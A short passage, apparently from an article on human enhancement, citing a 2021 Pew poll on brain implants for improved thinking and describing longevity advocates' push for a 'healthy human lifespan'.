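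Enhancement was less popular. In a Pew survey from late 2021, 56% said widespread use of brain implants to improve thinking would be bad for society, and 13% said it would be good. Both polls are old and asked about products that nobody could buy. Opinions might change quickly if a safe drug gave people ten more healthy years. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives asks legislators for a "healthy human lifespan", which is much easier to agree with than living to 120.
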